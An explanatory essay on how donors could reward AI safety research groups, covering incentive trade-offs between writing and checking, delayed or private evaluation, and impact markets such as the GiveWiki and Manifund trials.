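If an hour of writing papers is worth $100, an hour of checking is worth $160, and each extra hour of writing displaces half an hour of checking, the best reward for writing is $100 − $80 = $20 an hour. If each extra hour displaces 0.7 hours of checking, the best reward is −$12 an hour, so the donor should slightly discourage papers even though they are valuable. If writing papers makes checking easier, the displacement is negative and the reward should exceed $100 an hour.

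Many safety researchers care about the mission, so they would probably resist skipping checks to earn a bonus. But a ranking could do damage even if no group changed its behaviour, because groups that already preferred writing to checking would win more grants and grow, while careful groups would shrink.

A fixed wage also doesn't help a donor decide whom to hire. The same paper also concludes that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong rewards only for the first. As a compromise, a donor could pay by results for finding planted faults and support open-ended research with fixed grants lasting several years. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that businesses do something similar. Electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using outside agents, where they found each person's sales hard to measure. The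 compromise would be harder to apply to a group whose researchers learn what to study by building tools.

### Judging later, or by surprise

A donor could make gaming harder by judging research several years after it appears. In that time, fashions fade and other researchers try to repeat the results, and a group can't easily predict what readers will admire in five years.

The drawback is that the verdict may describe the group as it used to be. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter note that a school comparison adjusted for exam results at 16 applies, at the earliest, to students who enter three years after the ones it describes. If the comparison starts from results at 11, the delay is six years. In six years, a safety group might replace most of its staff, and AI models might change greatly.

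An evaluator could instead keep changing the measures, or choose them only after the groups have finished. This is a good defence against tuning a method to one benchmark, and is one reason IARPA's contest withheld its test models. But scores from different years would no longer be comparable, and groups would continue to neglect work that no likely measure could detect.

Keeping the results private would weaken the incentive to game them. One British scheme sends each school its own adjusted exam results and hides the other schools' names. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter worry that schools could quote such results selectively. The bigger drawback for donors is that they wouldn't see the results.

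### Rewarding results after the fact

Retroactive funding pays for work once people can see how it turned out. Suppose a researcher needs $50,000, and an investor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a foundation will later pay $400,000 for the results. The investor would receive $80,000 on average, and so has a reason to provide the money. In this system, called an impact market, the foundation doesn't have to predict which projects will succeed, and investors who know a researcher well can profit from what they know.

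Investors in an impact market would have a reason to ignore possible harm. Suppose the same project also has a 20 percent chance of doing $1 million of damage. Its expected effect is negative, but the investor still expects $80,000 because investors don't pay for the damage. The foundation would therefore need to judge whether a project had been reckless as well as whether it had worked.

The AI Safety GiveWiki tried a version that rewarded donors with influence instead of money. According to *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)*, it scored donors to past successful projects on how early and how much they gave, and on how successful the project was. It then recommended the projects that high-scoring donors were currently supporting. By the 2023 giving season, it was combining donations from 220 donors to 88 projects. *The GiveWiki's top picks in AI safety for the giving season* ranked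 FAR AI, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Alignment Research Center in the top three.

According to *The top AI safety bets for 2023*, the third round of evaluation had too few evaluators for the amount of work submitted, and only two pieces received more than two evaluations. Many of the top projects tied. The evaluations also affected the ranking only indirectly, by changing donors' scores, which then changed the scores of the projects those donors supported.

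The 220 donors probably shared many errors too, because donors read the same forums and copy each other.

The sums were small. *Regrant up to USD600,000 to AI safety projects with GiveWiki* reports that about 50 donors, with a combined $614,401 to give, wanted to use the recommendations. A donor who registered past gifts could expect to influence perhaps less than 10 percent of that total.

Manifund tried impact markets that paid money, beginning with small forecasting projects. After the first investments, it had to wait about six months for the projects to finish before anyone could judge them. Manifund's account, *What happened to impact markets?* (2026), concludes that small trials "didn't pan out" because the added complexity wasn't worth it at that scale and few people had the skill to pick projects as an angel investor picks companies. When the account's author proposed a conference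 session on the future of impact markets that year, nobody signed up.

Manifund still thinks impact markets are the best known way to coordinate charity on a large scale. It plans AI safety demonstrations with pretend dollars and published spreadsheets, and may start by comparing funds instead of individual groups. It also suggests that founders could get many of the same benefits by starting ordinary companies, where investors can buy shares and foundations can buy results.

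A reader of Manifund's account objected that most of the work a retroactive funder paid for would have happened anyway. Paying for finished work can't change that work, so the money does good only if it changes what people expect and therefore what they do next. The reader added that researchers won't respond much unless they are confident somebody will pay.

The same reader suggested giving extra, unrestricted money to grantees who have done well. Manifund's author replied that Coefficient Giving is already doing more of this, with very large, partly unrestricted grants to groups such as Redwood Research. Such grants don't repay the donors who took the early risk, but they don't require a market. They also let groups spend money on things that no ranking would include.
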